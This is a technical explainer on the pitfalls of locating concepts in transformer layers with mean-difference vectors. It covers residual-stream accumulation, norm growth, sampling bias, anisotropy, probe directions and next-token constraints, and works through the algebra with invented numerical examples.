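# Pitfalls in locating concepts in transformers by layerwise mean-difference vectors

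## Mean-difference vectors and what it means to locate a concept

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Researchers who study its inner workings often want to know which layer handles a given concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement. One common method uses mean-difference vectors. The researcher runs the model on texts with the concept and texts without it. At each layer, the researcher averages the model's internal activations over each group and subtracts one average from the other. The concept's reported location is the layer where this vector is longest or where a simple classifier best separates the two groups.

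The arithmetic is easy. What the result means depends on how a transformer builds up the vectors that go into it.

### The residual stream

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example in which the word "cat" becomes token number 1777 and then a long list of numbers beginning with 0.41. Each token position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A layer here means one transformer block, in which attention moves information between token positions and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

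Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the picture of the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the sum as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

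where $h_0$ is the token vector and the two terms in the bracket are the outputs of the attention part and the feed-forward network of layer $k$. Information in this sum persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. If layer 3 adds a component that marks a review as positive, that component is normally still there at layers 4, 5 and 6, whether or not those layers do anything with it.

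Layers do not take in the stream as it stands. Modern models normalise it before each block, according to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The older operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu(z)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

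$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many other models use, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Before the learned rescaling, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into the same vector, roughly (0.85, 1.13). So a layer responds to the direction of the stream and hardly at all to its length. But the normalisation is applied to a copy, so the stream itself keeps its length, which can grow from layer to layer.

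After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole step in one line:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\right)$$

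Here $h_L$ is the stream after the last layer and LN is the normalisation. For any given text, the final normalisation acts as a fixed rescaling, so each token's score is a sum of one contribution from each component, as *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) shows for RMSNorm. Whatever a layer adds to the stream therefore contributes directly to the scores of particular tokens.

### From two groups of texts to a curve

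The method starts with a contrast set, two groups of texts meant to differ only in the concept. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built four for *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They compared positive with negative movie reviews for sentiment; toxic sentences with detoxified rewrites for toxicity; true with false statements for truthfulness, such as one naming Tokyo as the capital of Japan and one naming Osaka; and questions that need several steps with questions that need a single fact for reasoning. The sentences about Japan differ in one word, but the reasoning questions come from two separate datasets, so any other difference between those datasets also affects the averages.

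At layer $\ell$ the mean-difference vector is

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}$$

with $\mu_\ell^{+}$ the mean activation on the texts that have the concept and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ the mean on the others. Papers also call it difference-of-means, difference-in-means or DiffMean, and they do not all compute it alike. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) takes the activation at the last token before the model's answer, and sorts texts into groups by the label the model itself predicts, even where that label is wrong. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, average over every token of every text.

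Researchers then compute a score at each layer. The simplest is the raw norm, the length of $v_\ell$ with no correction for the size of the activations. Dividing the raw norm by the average length of the activations at the same layer gives the relative norm, and dividing it by a measure of the spread within the groups gives the separation. Another score is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations at one layer. Accuracy is the share of unseen texts the probe classifies correctly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no cut-off between "yes" and "no". It equals the chance that a randomly drawn text with the concept scores higher than a randomly drawn text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Plotting any of these scores against layer gives a layer curve. To compare models of different sizes,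 researchers often replace the layer number with depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

Anisotropy complicates all of these scores. It means that a few directions or dimensions account for most of the activations' length or variance.

An invented example shows how the scores can disagree. A six-layer model with a two-dimensional residual stream processes positive and negative reviews. Within each group, the reviews' activations are normally distributed around the group mean, with equal spread in both dimensions.

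| Layer | Mean, positive | Mean, negative | Raw norm | Average length | Relative norm | Spread | Separation | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.8, 0.9) | (3.8, 0.7) | 0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 2 | (5.0, 1.3) | (4.7, 0.9) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 3 | (8.4, 2.5) | (7.2, 0.9) | 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 4 | (15.8, 2.9) | (14.0, 0.5) | 3.0 | 15 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 89% |
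| 5 | (26.1, 3.5) | (23.7, 0.3) | 4.0 | 25 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 6 | (61.6, 5.0) | (58.0, 0.2) | 6.0 | 60 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 77% |

At layer 3, the difference between the means is (8.4, 2.5) − (7.2, 0.9) = (1.2, 1.6), a vector of length 2. At layer 6 it is (3.6, 4.8), which is three times as long. Plotting the raw norm places sentiment at layer 6, plotting the relative norm places it at layer 3, and training probes places it at layer 4, where AUROC also peaks, at 0.96. A probe does worse at layer 6 than at any of the three layers before it, even though the difference vector is longest there, because the scatter has grown faster than the gap between the means. The first dimension accounts for nearly all of the length of the class means at every layer, a small example of anisotropy.

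### Why researchers use it, and the best-layer habit

Computing a mean-difference vector takes two averages and a subtraction. It requires labelled texts but no training, and it works well for recognising concepts. The strongest evidence for this is AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They took 500 concepts, had a language model write the texts containing each one, and gave every method 144 training examples per concept. They then tested detection at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. The average AUROC was 0.942 for mean differences, 0.940 for trained linear probes, and 0.938 for ReFT-r1, their own more elaborate method. These differences were not statistically significant. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into a large dictionary of features without using concept labels, reached only 0.695.

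This is a good result for detection, but it has little to do with location. A classifier that counted words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914 on the same task, so much of what the vectors detected was available from the wording. The scores also barely changed between the layers tested. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, mean differences scored 0.948 at layer 10 and 0.946 at layer 20. Layers that are equally good for detecting a concept can still differ in how well they work for changing what the model does. When Wu and colleagues added the same vectors to the residual stream to make the model write about the concept, the success score (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20. Averaged over both models, it was 0.239, compared with 0.894 for asking in the prompt.

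Researchers now build such vectors for large numbers of concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) has them for 1,036 concepts, each built from a thousand stories per pole. Most studies do not keep the whole layer curve. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) describes the dominant practice as picking the single "best layer", the depth at which a probe or mean-difference vector separates the two groups most. Henry grants that this is convenient and has empirical support. It is also sensible for many purposes, such as detecting toxic text, where it makes sense to use the layer at which the detector works best.

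Problems start when the best layer for a detector is taken to show where the model does something. Often no layer is clearly best. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found mathematical concepts separable across a broad plateau of layers, with no single layer standing out. On a plateau, sampling noise can determine which layer scores highest. With 72 test texts, about the number AxBench used per concept, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, enough to change the ranking of neighbouring layers. The choice of layer matters because the vectors in the study of mathematical concepts drifted as they went up the network. Compared across four layers, the two versions of a concept's vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction.

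### Four meanings of "the concept is at layer 15"

In the weakest sense of the phrase, a concept is located at layer 15 if a probe can tell the two groups of texts apart from the activations there. Ferrando and colleagues, whose example is a probe that separates positive from negative sentences, stress that high accuracy shows only a correlation between activations and labels. A probe can even succeed by memorising which words belong to which group, which is why researchers began to run control tasks with random labels (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

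A stronger claim is that the concept is formed at layer 15, meaning that this layer produces it. Because the stream accumulates, a concept that is easy to read at layer 15 may have been produced entirely by layers 10 to 14. As Henry puts it, the best layer shows where a concept is most legible but leaves open how it got there. Palit and colleagues therefore look for the steepest rise instead of the peak. Their "belief point" is the layer where the average probe score of the positive texts makes its largest single jump. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell at layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. They had included movie-review sentiment as a stable, early-layer baseline, but its score consolidated in the later layers too. This doesn't establish that the model works out sentiment late, because the score is a dot product between the probe's direction and the stream, and it can rise just because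 the stream's norm grows.

Locating a concept at layer 15 can also mean that later computation uses the concept as it stands there, so the model would behave differently without it. In practice, models do not always use the concepts that can be read from their activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a word's parent category could be recovered from activations, and whether the directions found that way controlled the model's word predictions. Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, often did reasonably well on the first test and poorly on the second. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into its underlying features and ranked them twice, by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked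 high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

Finally, the phrase can mean that the model is about to express the concept, so that layer 15 already partly encodes particular upcoming words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in late layers of Qwen3-1.7B that marks when the model will decline a question it cannot answer, and concludes that this direction is a commitment to an opening word, although it looks like self-knowledge. Under the unembedding, the direction's ten highest-scoring tokens were all variants of "as", and the next was "there", the second most common opening of the model's refusals. The study found this direction with a probe. The plain mean difference between the same groups gave a different direction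 because it also reflected the questions' topics and how current they were.

A model can also represent a concept without expressing it. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic remark, where the model's next word is a harmless "removed". When they deleted the features that fed only the toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, the probe score dropped from 102.5 to 41.3 and every predicted token stayed the same. Deleting the features that fed only the next-token prediction changed the token every time and left the probe score at 101.8. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where deleting the probe-only features also changed a quarter of the predicted tokens.

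A peak in a layer curve is direct evidence only for the first of these meanings, that the concept can be read at that layer. Each score compares two groups of vectors at a single layer, and the calculation does not depend on which earlier layer wrote the difference into the stream or whether any later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat probing as mostly correlational evidence and ask for targeted interventions, such as removing a direction from the stream, before anyone makes a causal claim.

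### Four other ways to get a peak

Even as evidence about reading, a peak may have little to do with how the model processes the concept. The simplest alternative explanation is norm growth. If all activations get longer with depth, the difference between two averages tends to get longer too, as the raw norm does at layer 6 of the invented model. Anisotropy can produce a peak when a few dominant dimensions differ slightly between the groups for an incidental reason, such as text length, and outweigh everything else in the vector. Output proximity can also produce one, because late layers tend to separate two groups when the model is about to produce different tokens for them. This can happen with almost any pair of groups whose texts are likely to continue differently. Token prediction concerns the content of the vector itself, which may consist largely of scores for a few upcoming words,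 such as the "as" that opened Qwen's refusals.

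## What the mathematics predicts about a layer curve

Several of these misleading peaks follow from the definitions alone. A few lines of algebra show that a curve can rise, fall or peak at layers that do nothing to the concept. The algebra also shows which scores each effect distorts, and by how much.

### Height, slope and update

Because the stream is a running sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, mean-difference vectors add up from layer to layer too:

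$$v_\ell = v_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

$\delta_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s mean output on texts with the concept minus its mean output on the other texts. Suppose layer 10 adds a difference of length 5, and every later layer has the same mean output for both groups. Then $\delta_\ell$ is zero from layer 11 on, and the raw norm stays at 5 until the end of the model.

The slope of the curve, meaning the change in height from one layer to the next, would correctly pick out layer 10 here. It fails when the vector turns. Squaring the sum gives

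$$\|v_\ell\|^2 = \|v_{\ell-1}\|^2 + 2\,v_{\ell-1}\cdot\delta_\ell + \|\delta_\ell\|^2$$

and a negative middle term can cancel the last one. If $v_9$ is (5, 0) and layer 10 adds (−2, 4), the new vector is (3, 4), which again has length 5. The layer has added a difference of length 4.5, and the slope is zero. Concept vectors do turn a lot in practice. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked their directions through stretches of layers around a peak in separation, and the average cosine similarity between the direction at the start of a stretch and the direction at its end was only 0.285. For a vector to turn that far without getting longer, the updates in between must add up to 1.2 times its own length. None of that would appear in the raw norm.

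Smoothing blurs the slope further. Henry averages the separation curve over three neighbouring layers before taking differences, which works out as

$$\text{velocity}_\ell = \frac{S_{\ell+1}-S_{\ell-2}}{3}$$

with $S$ the separation. A sudden jump at layer 10 therefore appears as three equal slopes at layers 9, 10 and 11. Henry uses this velocity only as a diagnostic and takes the boundaries of a concept's region from the separation curve itself.

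The length of the update, $\|\delta_\ell\|$, is a better measure of formation because it depends only on what the layer itself adds, but it needs a baseline. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* compared each real concept with 20 pseudo-concepts, each built from 90 randomly chosen texts. The vectors for real and pseudo-concepts turned equally fast, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers. If the vector's length stays constant, a turn of that size requires an update almost half as long as the vector. A large update at some layer can therefore come from a general rearrangement of the residual stream that has nothing to do with the concept.

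The cosine similarity between $\delta_\ell$ and $v_{\ell-1}$ would show which layers strengthen an existing difference and which rotate or erase it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) made the same comparison between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to, and found that the similarity changes abruptly around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

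Erasure happens even along random directions. *From Stories to Features* measured how feed-forward networks respond to a small change in the stream along a given direction. At block 10, the response partly cancelled the change, with a gain between −0.16 and −0.19 along whole-concept directions and about −0.33 along random ones. A concept's share of the stream can therefore rise at a layer that adds nothing to it, because the layer dampens other directions more.

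### Growth with depth

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why the stream gets longer. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up on average, and the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. After 48 layers that is 6.9. Another output of length 1 would barely change the stream's direction, so a layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to have much effect. Later layers in trained models do produce larger outputs, probably through the learned rescaling in their normalisation step.

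If each layer's output is a fixed proportion of the stream, the stream grows exponentially. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) derives this for a simplified network without normalisation, in which every layer multiplies the variance of the stream by $1+c$. A layer whose output is 30% as long as the stream and at right angles to it has $c = 0.09$ and lengthens the stream by about 4.5%. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured higher rates of 7.7% per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 32.6% in Qwen3-8B-Base.

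Growth of 4.5% per layer compounds to a factor of $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$ over 48 layers. The table follows two differences that both start with length 10 in a stream of length 100. One grows at the same rate as the stream. The other stays at length 10 because no later layer adds to it or removes it.

| Layer | Stream length | Growing difference: raw norm | Growing difference: relative norm | Fixed difference: raw norm | Fixed difference: relative norm |
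|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 202 | 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 409 | 41 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 48 | 827 | 83 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.01 |

The raw norm of the difference grows with depth and peaks at the last layer, for no reason specific to the concept. The relative norm is flat, and it is the better measure because each layer normalises the stream before using it, so the difference's effect depends on its size relative to the stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change what the model does. It scales every added vector to a fixed fraction of the stream's length at that layer, so that strengths are comparable between models.

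But the relative norm also has a false peak. For the fixed difference, it is highest at the start and then falls to about an eighth of that value. Later layers do receive a weaker signal, but the fall doesn't mean that any layer removed the concept.

The relative norm also fails to match the difference a layer receives when the groups' activations differ in length. If every positive text has the activation (11, 0) and every negative text has (10, 0), the relative norm is about 0.1. RMSNorm makes the two activations identical, so the next layer cannot respond to the difference.

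Uniform growth in the activations doesn't change separation or probe accuracy, because it multiplies the gap between the groups and the scatter within them by the same factor.

### Noise adds length

So far the group means have been exact. In practice researchers estimate them from a limited number of texts, and the estimation errors make the vector longer. With $n_+$ and $n_-$ independent texts in the two groups and covariance matrices $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, the expected squared raw norm is

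$$E\,\|\hat v\|^2 = \|\mu^+-\mu^-\|^2 + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{n_+} + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{n_-}$$

The trace, $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances in all dimensions, and its square root is the total spread of the group. Errors in different dimensions do not cancel out, because each contributes a small positive square, and these squares add up over the residual stream's thousands of dimensions.

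Suppose a researcher randomly assigns texts to two groups of 50, so the true difference between the groups is zero at every layer. The total spread is 100 at an early layer and 1,000 at a late one. At the early layer, the expected squared norm of the mean difference is 10,000/50 + 10,000/50 = 400, which gives a raw norm of about 20. At the late layer, the same calculation gives about 200, so the raw norm is ten times larger there even though the labels don't correspond to any concept.

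The false curve may even look convincing, because noise can produce a smooth curve. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* points out that the averages at every layer come from the same texts, so the layers share their sampling noise. Smoothness is therefore no evidence of a real effect. Adding texts reduces the noise slowly, and bringing the late norm down from 200 to 20 would take 5,000 texts per group.

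Dividing the mean difference by the spread removes the false peak, but random labels still produce a nonzero separation at every layer. With $n$ texts in each group and equal spreads, that separation is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. In the example, 20/100 and 200/1,000 are both 0.2. A measured separation of 0.3 from 50 texts per group corresponds to a true separation of roughly 0.22.

Statisticians met the same problem in gene data, where measurements also far outnumber samples. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, remove the bias at its source. Multiplying out the squared norm gives products between pairs of samples, and the only biased terms are those in which a sample meets itself. Leaving these out gives

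$$T = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} x_i\cdot x_j}{n_+(n_+-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} y_i\cdot y_j}{n_-(n_--1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} x_i\cdot y_j}{n_+n_-}$$

where, for a language model, $x$ stands for the activations on texts with the concept and $y$ for those on texts without it. The expected value of $T$ is exactly the true squared distance between the means.

$T$ still varies from sample to sample, by an amount that depends on anisotropy. In the late layer of the example, if 4,096 dimensions share the variance equally, Chen and Qin's formula gives $T$ a standard deviation of about 900, which is small next to the bias of 40,000 that $T$ removes. If one dimension has nearly all the variance, the standard deviation is about 57,000. One random shuffle of the labels might then produce a raw norm close to zero and the next a norm of 400, so a shuffled-label baseline for such a layer needs many shuffles.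 The baseline still has an advantage over Chen and Qin's significance test based on $T$, because that test relies on a normal approximation that fails when a few directions have most of the variance.

The direction of the vector stabilizes with fewer examples than these figures might suggest, at least for a clear contrast. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of 500 activation pairs per dataset at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For most of the 36 datasets, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and 150 pairs gave more than 0.95. The overlap between each subset and the full set inflates these similarities somewhat. Even pure noise would give about 0.55 with 150 of the 500 pairs.

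### A single dominant dimension

Several formulas go by the name of separation. Henry uses

$$S_\ell = \frac{\|\mu_\ell^+-\mu_\ell^-\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_{+,\ell}+\text{tr}\,\Sigma_{-,\ell}\right)}}$$

which divides the raw norm by the total spread within the groups. This total includes dimensions in which the two groups do not differ at all. Two dimensions are enough to show the consequences. In every row of the next table the group means are 1 apart along one axis, the groups are normally distributed with the same variances, and the axes are uncorrelated.

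| Variance along the gap | Variance on the other axis | Separation | Gap in standard deviations along its own axis | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 | 99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 99 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 52% |

Raising the variance of the irrelevant axis from 1 to 99 cuts the separation from 0.71 to 0.10, but a classifier can still tell the groups apart equally well. A layer curve can therefore peak when one dominant dimension shrinks for a few middle layers and then recovers. The separation rises sevenfold and falls again, while the best possible accuracy stays at 69%. The last two rows show the opposite failure, in which two layers have the same separation but one is far more readable than the other. Henry acknowledges this limitation and calls the score a practical proxy, chosen because it is stable and requires no training.

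Fisher's criterion avoids the problem. It looks for the direction $w$ along which the gap between the means is largest relative to the scatter in that same direction:

$$\max_w \frac{(w\cdot v)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w} = v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v, \qquad \text{reached at } w\propto\Sigma^{-1}v$$

The right-hand side is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap in units of the scatter along each direction and accounts for correlations between dimensions. The distance is 1.00, 1.00 and 0.10 for the three rows of the table. For normal distributions with equal covariance, it fully determines the best possible accuracy.

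The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 100 texts, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the distance is undefined. Having slightly more texts than dimensions is not enough either. Chen and Qin recount earlier work showing that Hotelling's test, the classical test based on this distance, loses power as the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples. Shrinkage pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, which makes the inverse computable but adds a setting to choose.

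Some compromises require fewer estimates. *A Note on High Dimensional Two Sample Mean Test* (2015) divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance, which takes 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million entries. This works perfectly for the table and would also work for a stream in which a few individual dimensions are enormous. It ignores correlations, so it helps less if the dominant direction is spread across many dimensions. Braun instead projects all activations onto the line through the two means and computes the discriminability index, $d'$, which is the distance between the projected means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Computing $d'$ requires only two variances, and the fourth column of the table lists its values.

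The choice between these measures can change a ranking. Across Braun's 36 datasets, $d'$ along the mean-difference line did not correlate significantly with $d'$ along Fisher's direction. Some of that disagreement may come from estimation error, because Braun fitted Fisher's direction to 1,000 activations in a 4,096-dimensional stream and measured $d'$ on the same activations. With so many dimensions, a linear rule can normally separate 1,000 points however they are labelled.

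### Differences that cancel

A mean-difference vector can also be short because the individual differences disagree. When the texts come in pairs, the vector is the average of the differences $\Delta_i$ within each pair. By Jensen's inequality, the length of an average never exceeds the average of the lengths:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|\Delta_i\| \;\geq\; \Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\Delta_i\Big\| = \|v\|$$

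Two differences of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have an average length of 1 and a mean of zero.

Braun measured how much length real difference vectors lose when they are averaged. Each of the 36 datasets consists of questions about an assistant's behaviour or personality, with one answer that shows a given trait and one that doesn't. Braun appended each answer to its question, recorded the activation at the answer token, and took the difference between the two activations. On average, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean vector in the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. The individual lengths varied by a similar amount in both groups, so Braun attributes most of the unreliability of steering to variation in the vectors' directions.

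These ratios translate into angles. If all $N$ differences have the same length and an average cosine similarity of $c$ with one another, then

$$\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} = \frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N} \approx c$$

for large $N$. A ratio of 2 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.25, and a ratio of 4 to 0.06. Half the length of a typical difference is gone even in the best datasets.

The agreement between two datasets' mean-difference vectors can change with depth, and this affects the layer curve for the pooled data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) compared true and false statements about which country a city is in with negated versions of the same statements ("is not in"). In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets. The directions were at right angles further up and aligned in later layers. If the difference within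 each dataset has length 10 at every layer, the pooled difference has a raw norm of 0 early on, 7.1 in the middle and 10 later, so the curve rises even though neither dataset's own difference grows.

In this case the rise does reflect something the model does. *The Geometry of Truth* suggests that early layers represent something like a close association between city and country, which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones, and that later layers represent truth more generally. But the raw norm alone cannot distinguish this shift from a growing difference within each dataset. Plotting the average length of the individual differences alongside the norm can distinguish them, provided the pairs are well matched. Braun's pairs share every word except the answer. If each pair were two unrelated movie reviews, most of each difference would come from plot, length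 and style, and the ratio would be high for any concept.

### Why a probe points elsewhere

A probe is trained to find the direction that best sorts the texts, which usually differs from the mean difference. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why using an example with two sensors on a person's head. One sensor picks up a brain signal and a strong heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives both sensors equally large weights, even though the second contains no brain signal.

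Their numerical example is less tidy and closer to the situation in a residual stream. The means of two groups are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the groups differ only in the first dimension. Both groups have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix}$$

The mean difference is (3, 0). Fisher's direction, $\Sigma^{-1}v$, is proportional to (1, 2), so the optimal classifier gives the second dimension, where the means are equal, twice as much weight as the first. It uses the second dimension to cancel noise in the first, which raises accuracy from 93% with the first dimension alone to 99%.

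Suppose two layers have these same means and variances. At the earlier layer, the two dimensions are uncorrelated, and the best probe scores 93%. The later layer only adds the correlation, and the best probe scores 99%. The probe curve peaks at the later layer because the correlation makes some unrelated variation easier to subtract, even though the mean-difference vector and the separation are unchanged.

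*The Geometry of Truth* proves that logistic regression, the most common type of probe, converges to the same direction $\Sigma^{-1}v$ when both groups are normally distributed with equal covariance and there is enough data. It also tested how much the choice of direction matters to the model by shifting the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary along a given direction and checking whether LLaMA-2-13B then labelled them true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 makes false statements look as true as real ones, the mean difference from the city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In LLaMA-2-70B the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 for the mean difference and 0.55 for logistic regression.

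Haufe and colleagues recover the direction of the mean difference from a probe by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, this turns (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0). Researchers with a trained probe can use this step to see which dimensions differ between the groups.

The mean difference excludes unrelated variation only if that variation is the same on average in both groups. If the positive reviews are also longer, the vector includes a direction for length. According to a theorem that *The Geometry of Truth* takes from earlier work on erasing concepts, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess under the usual loss functions if the group means are equal. Probe accuracy above chance on unseen texts therefore implies some true mean difference, however small.

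### What the next token forces

The last layers face a constraint that earlier ones do not, because their output has to produce the right probabilities. Let $h$ be the stream after the final normalisation and $w_a$ the row of the unembedding for token $a$. The softmax formula gives

$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot h = \log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

for any two tokens $a$ and $b$. Averaging over each group of texts and subtracting turns this into a statement about the mean-difference vector at the output:

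$$(w_a-w_b)\cdot v_{\text{out}} = \text{mean log-odds}_+ - \text{mean log-odds}_-$$

Suppose the texts are reviews that stop just before the verdict. The model assigns "great" four times the probability of "awful" after positive reviews, and the reverse after negative ones. The log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, so the right-hand side is 2.77. If the unembedding rows of the two words are a distance of 1 apart, the mean-difference vector must be at least 2.77 long. Any model that predicts these words correctly must separate the two groups at the output, even if it represents nothing about sentiment except which of the two words comes next.

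The same holds for concepts that have no obvious word of their own. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) works with the mean last-layer activation of all contexts that precede a given token; call it $m_c$ for token $c$. If a concept affects the output only through the choice of next token, its mean-difference vector is a weighted sum of these means:

$$v_{\text{out}} = \sum_c \left(p_+(c)-p_-(c)\right) m_c$$

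where $p_+(c)$ and $p_-(c)$ are the shares of texts in each group that continue with token $c$. If 70% of formal letters continue with "I" and 30% with "We", against 10% and 90% of informal ones, the vector for formality is 0.6 times the difference between the "I" mean and the "We" mean.

Training may push the groups further apart than the probabilities require. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analysed a model that can place its final activations freely and trains until its loss is as low as the data allow. In that limit, the activations for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens converge on a single direction, regardless of how often each token follows. Activations for contexts with no possible next token in common end up with low correlation. A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories showed the predicted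 pattern, but it had a vocabulary of 104 tokens and 128 dimensions. Real language models have many more tokens than dimensions and never fit their training data so closely.

The theory concerns final activations. For earlier layers, the evidence comes from small experiments by Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*. They trained transformers on invented languages. In one language, an input such as "dark red, small circle" had to produce the single token for a red circle. Early in training, the last-layer activations of red circles and red squares were similar because of the shared colour. After long training, the larger models' activations for the eight output tokens came closer to being equally different from one another. Across layers, grouping by output token was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by colour and shape could remain visible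 in earlier and intermediate layers. A score of the distance between groups would tend to rise towards the end of such a model whenever the groups lead to different tokens.

The algebra does not determine how early the rise begins, because the residual stream is a sum and any layer could add the difference required at the output. The token position at which researchers take the activations also matters. Some studies average over every token of a text, so their vector reflects predictions of the words throughout the text, and these words differ between positive and negative reviews.

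At the output, a nonzero mean difference $v_{\text{out}}$ generally means that the two groups have different average log-odds for at least one pair of tokens. This is because a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the stream has only a few thousand dimensions, so the differences between unembedding rows generally span the stream. A long vector can still correspond to a small change in the scores, because the unembedding amplifies some directions much less than others.

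## Measurements of how activations grow and stretch with depth

Activations in real models grow with depth, as we assumed in the algebra. The worked example's rate of 4.5% per layer comes from GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and residual stream vectors also grow with depth in newer models. A few dimensions and a few tokens grow far more than the rest. Researchers can correct for these effects in several ways, and the correction they choose can determine where a concept appears to peak.

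### Growth of the residual stream

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the residual stream grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. This holds for dozens of prompts, some written by hand and others by GPT-4, and at every token position except 0, which holds the marker that opens the text. The norm at position 0 rises sharply in the early layers, stays high and drops near the end, so the 1.045 figure excludes that position.

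The residual stream grows faster in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of its entries, which is proportional to its norm, rises from about 2 to nearly 16 over twelve layers. But in some of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm shrinks in the later layers.

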